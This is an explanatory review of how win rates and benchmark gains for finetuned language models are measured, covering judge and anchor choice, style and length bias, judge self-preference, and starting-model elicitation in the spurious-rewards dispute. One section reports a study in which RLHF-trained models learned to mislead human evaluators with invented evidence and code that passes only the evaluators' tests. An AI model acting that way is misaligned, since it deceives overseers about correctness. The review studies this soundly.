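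In a test of this theory, six language models judged 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated, and ranked each set. No judge produced a full cycle on either set, although 4% to 29% of triples had contradictions among ties. When the order of two school texts was swapped, the small model Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4-nano. Their rankings nonetheless matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Consistency on distant pairs was the best predictor of an accurate ranking. This result agrees with the theory, but it comes from only 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and the texts were written by people rather than being competing answers from models.

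### Different judges and different sampling

Two papers may also have used different judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models. LMArena users had already voted on these pairs. Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking of the nine models with the human one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

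Agreement with the voters ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Luna ordered 15 of the 36 pairs of models differently from the voters, and the other two each ordered 2 differently. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both scored 0.67, so the more powerful Claude judges agreed with the voters less than Haiku did. Nine models is a small sample, and the voters weren't necessarily right. But if changing the judge can reorder models on the same answers, win rates from different judges are not directly comparable, even against the same anchor.

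A model uses random numbers to pick each token of its answer, and researchers can give two models the same random numbers or separate ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice can change win rates. With three or more models, it can even change their ranking, no matter how many answers the researchers collect.

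As an idealised example, suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and training improves every answer by 1 point. If the two models use separate random numbers, the new model wins about 56% of comparisons. If shared random numbers always paired an answer with its own improved version, it would win 100%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things about the same two models.

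This problem doesn't arise on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, because sharing random numbers between models leaves the expected difference in their scores unchanged. In experiments, sharing also cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to reduce the number when the models are finetuned from the same pretrained model, since their answers should be similar. Papers that report win rates should at least state whether the models shared random numbers.

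### The choice of anchor

A benchmark can remove many of these differences by fixing the prompts, the judge and the anchor. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) explains that benchmarks use one anchor to save money. Comparing 20 models with each other takes 190 pairings, but using one of them as the anchor reduces this to 19.

The ranking then depends on the anchor. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the anchor in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. On average, 61% of models held the same position in any two of the resulting rankings, and only 20% held the same position in all 20 rankings. This measure is strict, because even a move from fifth to sixth place counts as a change.

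No outright cycle appeared among the 20 models when the researchers balanced the order of answers, but one appeared when they assigned the order at random and asked the judge only once. In that cycle, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

Rankings can shift without any cycle, because the sizes of the wins don't chain exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of the comparisons between them, so both should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. With Claude 3 Opus as the anchor, GPT-4-Turbo looks four points better than a model it only draws with. (GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge here, which may not have hurt its chances.)

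Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, asked which anchors work best. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2, which took 866,250 judgments. For each judge, they built a reference ranking from all the pairings and checked, for each anchor, how closely comparisons against that anchor alone could reproduce it.

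With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's τ against the ranking from the full set of pairings ranged from 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor to 0.82 with o3. Of the 231 pairs of models, 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma 3 27B and 21 with o3. Against the human ranking from LMArena, the same two anchors scored 0.51 and 0.32. Across the five judges, the gap between the best and worst anchors was 0.13 to 0.19 against the full set of pairings and 0.18 to 0.31 against the human ranking. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 against the human ranking, so the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. However, even the full set of pairings never scored much above 0.5 against the human ranking, so an anchor that closely reproduces a judge's ranking may be reproducing a poor one.

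The worst anchors were mostly at the top and bottom of the ranking. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, and those prompts don't help rank the other models when o3 is the anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their results against the anchor differ. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

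An anchor in the middle is best because it separates the most pairs of models. If k of m models beat the anchor on a prompt and the rest lose, the prompt separates k(m − k) pairs. This number is zero when k is 0 or m and largest when half of the models win, but even then it is only about half of all pairs. The observed shares could exceed 50% because the judge also distinguished slight wins from clear ones and could call ties.

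### How many prompts does a small edge need?

Uninformative prompts make an evaluation more expensive. Suppose that one model does better than another on a share p of the prompts that separate them. To tell this apart from an even split, a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success needs approximately

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

informative prompts. Dividing by the informative share gives the total. Don-Yehiya and colleagues worked this out for their best and worst anchors.

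| Share of informative prompts won | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best anchor | Total with the worst anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2 has 750 prompts, so it cannot reliably detect a 55% edge with any of the anchors. At the average informative share, that would take 1,143 prompts, or 930 with a test that also uses the size of each win.

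In a direct comparison between a finetuned model and its starting model, only ties are uninformative, and the second column gives the number of non-tied verdicts needed. Roitman's advice to use at least 500 prompts therefore seems slightly too low. With 500 prompts and no ties, the test would detect a true 55% win rate about 72% of the time. A researcher who requires an observed win rate above 55% would miss such a model half the time. Larger effects need far fewer prompts. In the earlier 60-to-66 example, the finetuned model won 71% of the questions on which the two models differed, and about 37 such questions would have been enough.

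By the same arithmetic, comparing two finetuned models through a starting model takes more prompts when both beat it easily. Suppose one finetuned model would beat the other 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and if the verdicts against the anchor are independent, it also wins 55% of the informative prompts whichever anchor the researchers use. The choice of anchor changes only the share of prompts that are informative. With an anchor midway between the two models, half of the prompts are informative, and the comparison takes about 1,230 prompts. If the two models beat the anchor 90% and 92% of the time, only one prompt in six is informative, and the comparison takes about 3,700. Each prompt needs two judgments, one for each model, while a direct comparison needs 617 judgments in all if there are no ties.

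More prompts help only if the judge tends to prefer the same model as human voters. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models for which voters had a clear preference, defined as a win rate at least 10 points from 50%. As judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the voters' preference reliably on 22 of the pairs with only 25 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to match it reliably on 8 pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16, at every sample size tested. On those pairs the judge either preferred the other model or was close to undecided, so more verdicts would mostly have measured the judge's own preference more precisely.

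### A model and its own finetune

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were least consistent among models of similar strength, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an anchor works best when it is similar in strength to the models it is compared with. These findings are compatible. When the anchor is much stronger or weaker than the models, the judge gives the same verdict almost every time, which is consistent but does little to tell the models apart. When the anchor is similar in strength, the verdicts vary, partly because the models have different strengths on different prompts and partly because the judge is unsure. The judge's random errors average out over many prompts, but adding prompts on which every model beats the anchor doesn't help show which model is better.

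Neither study set out to compare models with their own finetunes, so applying their results to finetuning is an inference. Light training usually leaves a model close to where it started, so the starting model should be an informative anchor for comparing several lightly trained finetunes. But the judge will often be unsure which answer is better, and the order of answers may decide many verdicts, so balancing the order matters more here than on a leaderboard with large gaps. After heavy training, nearly every finetune beats the starting model, so win rates against it still show that training helped but are a poor guide to which training helped most.

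Brocai and Becker's reassurance also applies poorly to finetuning studies. A leaderboard can tolerate noisy verdicts between closely ranked models because pairs that are far apart in ability fix most of the order. A finetuning study with two models has only one pair, probably a close one, so a small bias in the judge, for instance towards the finetuned model's style, could decide the result.

For a study with a natural comparison, such as a new training method against an existing one, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using the newly trained model as the anchor and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. With only two models, the choice of anchor doesn't matter, because A's win rate against B is 100% minus B's win rate against A. With more models, it determines which comparisons the researchers run. Researchers introducing a method would compare their model directly with the starting model,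 a DPO model and a PPO model, instead of comparing all three finetuned models with the starting model. Each claim about the new method then rests on a direct comparison, and the comparison with the starting model still isolates the effect of training. However, the researchers can no longer say whether the DPO model beats the PPO model.

### Better comparisons and what they cost

The best remedy for the two papers at the beginning is to compare their finetuned models directly, with the same prompts and the same judge. This needs no chaining or anchor. It would show which model is better, but the result would still mix the effect of training with the difference between the starting models. To compare the training methods, someone would have to apply both to the same starting model.

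With three models, comparing every pair takes three pairings, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor, so there is no reason to use an anchor. As models are added, the number of pairings grows faster when every pair is compared. The table gives the counts for 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with one judgment per comparison. Judging each pair in both orders doubles every figure in the last column.

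| Method | Pairings | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor from among the 20 | 19 | 15,295 |
| Three anchors from among the 20 | 54 | 43,470 |
| Swiss-style tournament | 65 | 52,325 |
| Round-robin, every pair | 190 | 152,950 |

In the round-robin version, Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to all the pairings at once, so no single opponent determined a model's score. With answer length corrected for in both cases, Kendall's τ with LMArena's human ranking rose from 0.821 with AlpacaEval's usual anchor to 0.863 with the round-robin. The round-robin put 4 more of the 190 model pairs in the same order as LMArena, but required ten times as many judgments. The length correction alone had improved the one-anchor ranking by 18 pairs, so answer length was a larger problem than the anchor on this benchmark.

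Their alternative to the round-robin needs fewer matches. It borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records. A new model is first compared with a random opponent. After each match, the method updates the estimated strengths and pairs the new model with the closest opponent it hasn't yet faced. The number of matches for each new model grows only with the logarithm of the number of models already ranked. The resulting rankings agreed with the human one almost as well as the round-robin rankings did. But most of the method's judgments compare closely matched models, where judges are least consistent, so it depends on balanced ordering and enough prompts.

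Adding anchors helps too, with diminishing returns. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the ranking from a single random anchor correlated with the full ranking at an average τ of 0.92, and τ rose as they added more anchors. Using only the strongest model as the anchor gave 0.82, so avoiding that choice improved τ more than adding random anchors did.

A single mid-strength anchor is the remedy that takes the fewest resources, but which model counts as mid-strength depends on the models being compared, so the anchor has to change as they improve. Researchers can check a candidate anchor on a small sample first. Informative shares estimated from only 10 prompts had a correlation of at least 0.86 with those from the full set. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend reporting the informative share alongside the results.

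All of these methods need the models' answers, not just their published win rates. Xu and colleagues could run 190 pairings without generating new answers because the AlpacaEval leaderboard stores each model's answers. If a finetuning paper publishes its model's answers to a common set of prompts, later researchers only need to run the judging to make the direct comparison.

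## Does a higher win rate mean a more capable model?

A judge may prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because it is longer, has tidier formatting, sounds more confident or agrees with the user. Measuring capability, meaning how many problems a model can solve, requires a check that ignores style, such as an answer key or a set of tests for a program. Training can raise a model's win rate without changing its score on that check.

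Style is especially likely to distort comparisons with the starting model. The comparison isolates the effect of training, which includes changes in style, so a higher win rate can't distinguish a model that learned to solve harder problems from one that learned to add headings. Models from different developers usually differ in both knowledge and style, but a finetuned model often has almost the same knowledge as its starting model, so style can account for most of the difference the judge sees. RLHF adds to the problem by rewarding whatever people prefer or reward models score highly, whether or not it helps solve the task.

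More prompts don't fix the problem, because a style that training added to nearly every answer biases nearly every verdict in the same direction.

### Winning on style alone

A simple test of a judge is to change a model's style without training it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4 Turbo, comparing its standard answers on AlpacaEval with answers it gave when asked for as much detail as possible. The detailed answers won 64.3% of the time, which is almost a strong improvement by Roitman's rule of thumb. When asked to be concise but still include everything necessary, the model won only 22.9% of the time. Its knowledge was the same throughout, but some of the extra detail may have been useful, so the whole change isn't necessarily bias.

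Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated style from content more carefully. Five language models judged 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. They also judged 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. Soumik's score is the share of pairs on which a judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share on which it chose the other. Adding 1 to that score and halving the result gives a win rate that counts each tie as half a win.

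| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 48% |

With three of these judges, a model that had learned only to use markdown could score about as well against its starting model as InstructGPT did against GPT-3. Judging each pair in both orders would not remove this advantage, because the markdown answer has its headings in either position. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, so the length of a finetuned model's answers could raise its win rate with some judges and lower it with others.

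People may also find markdown easier to read, in which case the judges' preference would be partly justified. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This suggests that people mildly prefer markdown and the judges prefer it much more strongly, but 30 pairs and two annotators are thin evidence. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, one of its main claims is that every judge prefers shorter answers, which its measurements don't support. The judges are also older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer judges.

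### What length control removes

Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction for length that AlpacaEval adopted. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the anchor's.

For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. A regression splits the log-odds of that probability into three parts:

log-odds = model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term.

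The model term is the same for every instruction and represents the model's general advantage over the anchor. The instruction term lets that advantage vary with the instruction's difficulty. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the anchor's. Because tanh levels off, an answer one standard deviation longer counts as 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer counts as 0.96.

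To fit the regression, Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. The coefficient φ is large if the model tends to win on the instructions where its answers are longest. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction and average the results.

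For example, suppose a finetuned model has a 70% chance of winning on an instruction where its answer is one standard deviation longer. The log-odds are 0.85. If φ is 0.8, length accounts for 0.61 of this, and the remaining 0.24 corresponds to a win rate of 56%. (The example leaves out the instruction term.)

The correction made a large difference. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 64.3% to 51.6% with detailed answers and rose from 22.9% to 41.9% with concise ones. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with LMArena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One open model, trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling, wrote answers 28% longer than the anchor's, while an older version of GPT-4 wrote answers little more than half as long as the anchor's. The open model led 34.9% to 15.8% before the correction, but afterward the two were nearly level, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

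The correction also removes improvements that need more words. Suppose training teaches a model to check its working or to mention a drug interaction that it used to leave out. Its answers become longer and better, and they win most often where it has added the most. The regression does not account for why the judge preferred those answers, so it attributes part of the improvement to length and removes it. Length does sometimes indicate quality. When Soumik cut answers short enough to make them incomplete, all five judges preferred the complete versions, in 88% to 100% of cases. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers had the same length.

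The opposite error is possible too. If finetuning makes almost every answer much longer, the length term is close to φ on nearly every instruction. It is then almost indistinguishable from the model term, so we can't tell from the verdicts which of the two caused the wins. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute unclear cases to the model. They wanted to prevent people from gaming the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters so that the resulting losses are discounted. This trick raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty, and to 12.2% with it. But the penalty probably also means that the correction removes only part of the effect of a uniform increase in length, which finetuning can easily produce. Papers should therefore report the raw win rate, the corrected one and the average length of each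 model's answers.

### Who is judging?

A win rate also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model's training. In 2023, Meta trained the Llama 2-Chat models with several rounds of RLHF and measured their win rate against ChatGPT after each round, using its own reward models as judges. The training had pushed Llama 2-Chat towards answers that these reward models scored highly, so a bigger win with them was to be expected. When Meta repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. In a separate human evaluation of helpfulness, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, which gives a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half. The human evaluation used different prompts, so its result isn't directly comparable, but it suggests a much narrower lead.

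Judges can also favour their own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large won 45.5% when it judged itself, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus judged. Self-preference can explain only part of this gap, because Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a higher win rate than the other judges did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so here the choice of judge changed only the win rates.

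A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or it may simply write better ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate these explanations. They had two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade answers from 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. They treated two answers to a question as equally good if their average grades differed by no more than 0.25. They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such pairs and subtracted a baseline calculated without the judge's own answers. More capable judges weren't reliably less biased, and some were more biased. Asking the judges to compare the answers on separate qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

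The method assumes that the two grading models can recognise equal quality. On 1,000 answers the researchers chose for being hard to tell apart, the automatic labels matched three experts' labels on 79.8% of pairs. This agreement is decent, but some real differences in quality could still be mistaken for bias.

In finetuning studies, the main worry is a judge that is the starting model, belongs to the same family or wrote the training data. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), another study of self-preference, found that the style of the answers and the data used to finetune the judge both affect this bias. A model that learns to imitate a judge's writing could plausibly benefit from that judge's self-preference. If the starting model judges its own finetune, it could instead favour the old style.

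Using several judges protects against the quirks of any one judge, but not against biases they share. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade answers from 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had correlations of about 0.99, but their grades for individual answers had an average correlation of only 0.72. The agreement on rankings is less impressive than it looks, because the models ranged from raw pretrained models averaging as little as 1.2 points out of 10 to reasoning models averaging up to 7.8. A finetuned model and its starting model are usually much closer in quality.

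One of the answers was an investor presentation for a private tutoring company in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10, praising its formatting and confident projections but missing that China had banned the business model in 2021. Song and colleagues then had judges write down relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before setting the grading criteria. Claude's grade fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

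With this method, the average correlation between the judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.67 to 0.53 on answers from Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement came mostly from shared reliance on surface features. The tutoring example supports this, but the overall fall in agreement is weaker evidence. The judges all used the same criteria in the original setup, but each wrote its own in the new one. Judges with different criteria will disagree more even if formatting doesn't affect their verdicts. The study also had no human grades to show which set of verdicts was more accurate.

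### Training that misled human evaluators

People can also approve of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this more common. They trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers, and measured people's approval and the models' correctness before and after training.

For the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers ran RLHF twice from the same supervised model. The reward model learned from human verdicts on such arguments in one run and from general preferences between chatbot answers in the other. For the programming task, the model had to write a program that passed a full set of tests, but its training reward depended only on the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who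 tended to write a few simple tests of their own.

The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programming evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the starting model or the trained one, and earned more for correct verdicts.

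| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so its increase can't come from the trained model attempting different questions. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. If an approved answer beat a rejected one and all other pairs tied, the programming model would have a win rate of about 57% against its starting model, which is above Roitman's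 threshold for a meaningful improvement.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models were never given the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not measure correctness, but a persuasive argument could still score well.

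Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preference version, giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning, but again cut the model's passages short and withheld them from the reward model, the model learned very little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result.

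The original researchers told the critics that they had limited the information intentionally, because human evaluators can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention this aim and presented the setup as standard practice. The critique reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would also judge the corrected model more accurately. The original code also shortened about a third of the programming problems, but nobody has retrained the programming model on the full versions.

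The evaluators had the passages and still approved more wrong answers after training. The study is therefore good evidence that approval can rise without correctness when the reward can't measure correctness, though it offers little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

### When preference is what matters

Many of the tasks people give language models have no single correct answer. If readers prefer one summary because its layout makes the main point easier to find, it is a better summary for them. A model that learns to write such summaries has improved in a way that matters, even if it has gained no knowledge. A measure of quality for cover letters or wedding speeches would be odd if it ignored what people like. For tasks like these, the win rate supports the claim that people prefer the finetuned model's answers, which may be all the developer wants to know.

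Advice is harder to evaluate. A patient may prefer a confident, reassuring answer and only later discover that it was wrong, so a preference at the time of reading is not enough to show that the advice was good.

Using expert judges who don't know which model wrote each answer only partly solves the problem. It prevents them from favouring a model by name, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were also blinded and fairly experienced, and they still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers to reading questions. Time probably matters as much as expertise. The answer key for the same questions came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Style can also reveal which answer came from the finetuned model, so researchers should format both answers the same way before the experts see them.

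Expertise should help most in fields with shared standards. When Song and colleagues had language-model judges write down relevant knowledge first, agreement rose for educational and academic writing and fell slightly for literature. This result is only suggestive for human experts, but two novelists may well disagree more about a horror story than two statisticians would about a regression.

### Reading win rate and accuracy together

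When a task has correct answers, researchers can measure accuracy alongside the win rate. The table shows which conclusion each combination of results supports, provided both measurements cover the same kind of task.

| | Verified accuracy rises | Verified accuracy is flat |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate rises | The model solves more of the tested problems, and the judge prefers its answers | The judge prefers the new answers, but there is no evidence of greater capability |
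| Win rate is flat | The model solves more of the tested problems, but the judge doesn't notice or doesn't value this | There is no evidence that training helped |

The corrected rerun by Chandna and colleagues is close to the case where both win rate and accuracy rise, although its judge was the reward model used in training. Even when both rise, that doesn't prove the judge rewarded better problem-solving. The win rate might have risen because of markdown, and accuracy because the model learned the test's answer format.

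Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. If a mathematics or coding model's win rate rises in the same way, that is a reason to check whether its new answers are only more persuasive. For a writing assistant, the same result can be a success, since the accuracy test may not measure anything its users care about.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the model often chose the right answer but argued for it badly. A win rate can also stay flat because of frequent ties or too few prompts.

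If neither measure changes, the training may have had no effect, or the evaluation may have missed its effect. A model that became much better at Korean would show no change on either measure if all the prompts and test questions were in English.

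## What happens when the starting model is tested badly?

The gain from finetuning is the difference between two scores, so an error in the starting score distorts it even when the final score is correct. Take the model that went from 60% to 66% on 1,000 questions, and suppose the marking software wrongly rejects a tenth of the starting model's correct answers. The measured starting score is then 54%. If training also taught the model to write its answers in a format the software accepts, the final score of 66% is still correct. The reported gain is then 12 points instead of 6, and headroom closed is 26% instead of 15%.

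If a test understates the starting model's score by e₀ and the finetuned model's by e₁, then

measured gain = true gain + e₀ − e₁.

Equal errors cancel, so it makes sense to test both models in the same way. But identical conditions don't guarantee equal errors, because training often removes the cause of an error. For example, a pretrained model may ignore an instruction to put its final answer in a box, and training that rewards boxed answers soon teaches it to comply. Elicitation is the researchers' term for the prompts, sampling settings, token limits and answer parsing they use to bring out what a model can do. The same elicitation can bring out most of one model's ability and much less of another's.

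Better formatting helps anyone who would otherwise run the starting model with a poor prompt. But it isn't evidence that training taught the model any mathematics, and the training was unnecessary if a better prompt has the same effect.

### How a test understates a model

The prompt alone can make a large difference to the starting model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model pretrained largely for mathematics, before any further training. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

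| Prompt | Correct answers | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The label "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions from an evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Short instructions from SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Qwen's default prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt both tell the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The main difference is that the default gives this instruction in a system message before the question, while SimpleRL-Zoo puts it after. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt scored 13.8 points higher. The highest-scoring prompt was "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, which contains no instructions.

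Answer parsing explains part of the low default score. The software couldn't parse 21.1% of the answers given under the default prompt. If those answers had been correct as often as the parsed ones, the model would have scored about 63%. But the "Math Problem" label produced even fewer parseable answers and still scored higher than the default, so the prompts must also have changed how well the model solved the problems.

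Putting worked examples in the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, can help with both format and method. It matters most for models that have had only pretraining, because examples such as four solved problems show what kind of text should come next, which would otherwise be unclear.

Temperature and token limits affect finetuned models as well. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models at temperatures from 0 to 1 on three mathematics benchmarks and found that a model's average score could vary by up to 15 points. The best temperature differs between models, so testing a starting model and its finetune at the same temperature can favour either one. Short token limits cut off long solutions before they reach an answer, so the test marks them wrong. For most of the models the paper surveyed, the developers had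 allowed 32,768 tokens, but for Oat-Zero and LIMR, two models trained with reinforcement learning, they had allowed only about 3,000.

A token limit can also lower the scores of models that repeat themselves. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math models often did so. When they trained these models with a reward that depended only on avoiding obvious repetition, the models' mathematics scores rose. A model that stops repeating itself is more likely to finish its solutions within the limit, whether or not it has learned any mathematics.

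Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, raise a problem with testing models that have had only pretraining. Such a model predicts plausible text, and a plausible continuation of a textbook question may be a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the mistake. A wrong answer from the model might therefore not be a failed attempt at the right one. The score still measures how often the model answers correctly under that prompt, but it is a poor measure of how much mathematics the model could do.

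### The dispute over random rewards

These problems became prominent in 2025 with a series of papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for instance against a known solution, and rewards the model if it is correct. Several papers reported that models improved almost as much when the reward carried little or no information.

In a blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven of the most widely shared papers with official figures from Qwen or with standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores. In quite a few cases, the finetuned model scored below a properly tested starting model. They suspected that the low starting scores had the usual causes, such as wrong formats, poor answer parsing, unsuitable temperatures, differing token limits and a lack of few-shot examples.

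In *Spurious Rewards*, the most striking of the seven, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. The first rewarded correct answers, the second rewarded answers that matched the model's own most common answer before training, and the third rewarded only answers that matched known wrong ones. The fourth, a format reward, went to any response with something in the answer box. The fifth was random and gave each response a 50% chance of reward.

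The table shows the gains over the paper's starting score of 49.4% and over the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model.

| Reward | Final score | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

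Random rewards achieved 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from the lower starting score, but only 46% when measured from the higher one. The format reward's gain disappears with the higher starting score, because its final score of 63.2% is the same as the untrained model's score with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt.

The last column has a weakness, because the starting and final scores come from different test setups. A reader of the blog post objected that a better setup might raise both scores equally, in which case the gains in the paper would be correct. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that both models should be tested the same way, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models hadn't been released. They argued that their main point still held, since a gain that better test settings can reproduce is weak evidence of improved reasoning.

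This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the size of the true gain. The only missing score is that of the model trained on random rewards when tested in the better setup. If that score were still 70.8%, the gain would be 6.5 points. For the gain to remain 21.4 points, the score would have to be 85.7%. In the same setup, the best model Hochlehnert and colleagues tested that was trained from this starting point with real rewards scored 79.4%, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. It would be very surprising if a model trained on random rewards beat both, so the true gain is probably well below 21.4 points.

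Shao and colleagues themselves addressed the issue of prompts. They published the scores for the five prompts in an appendix. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they pointed out that placeholder text alone raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, only two points less than the gain from random rewards. They also trained the model under several prompts and describe their results as robust. The post links to their code and models, so others can now run the missing test. The abstract of the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps the 21.4-point and 29.1-point gains.

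### Why random rewards helped at all

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shao and colleagues think that training with random rewards brings out abilities from pretraining, and they never claimed that it teaches mathematics. They have fairly good evidence for one way that the training brings out these abilities.

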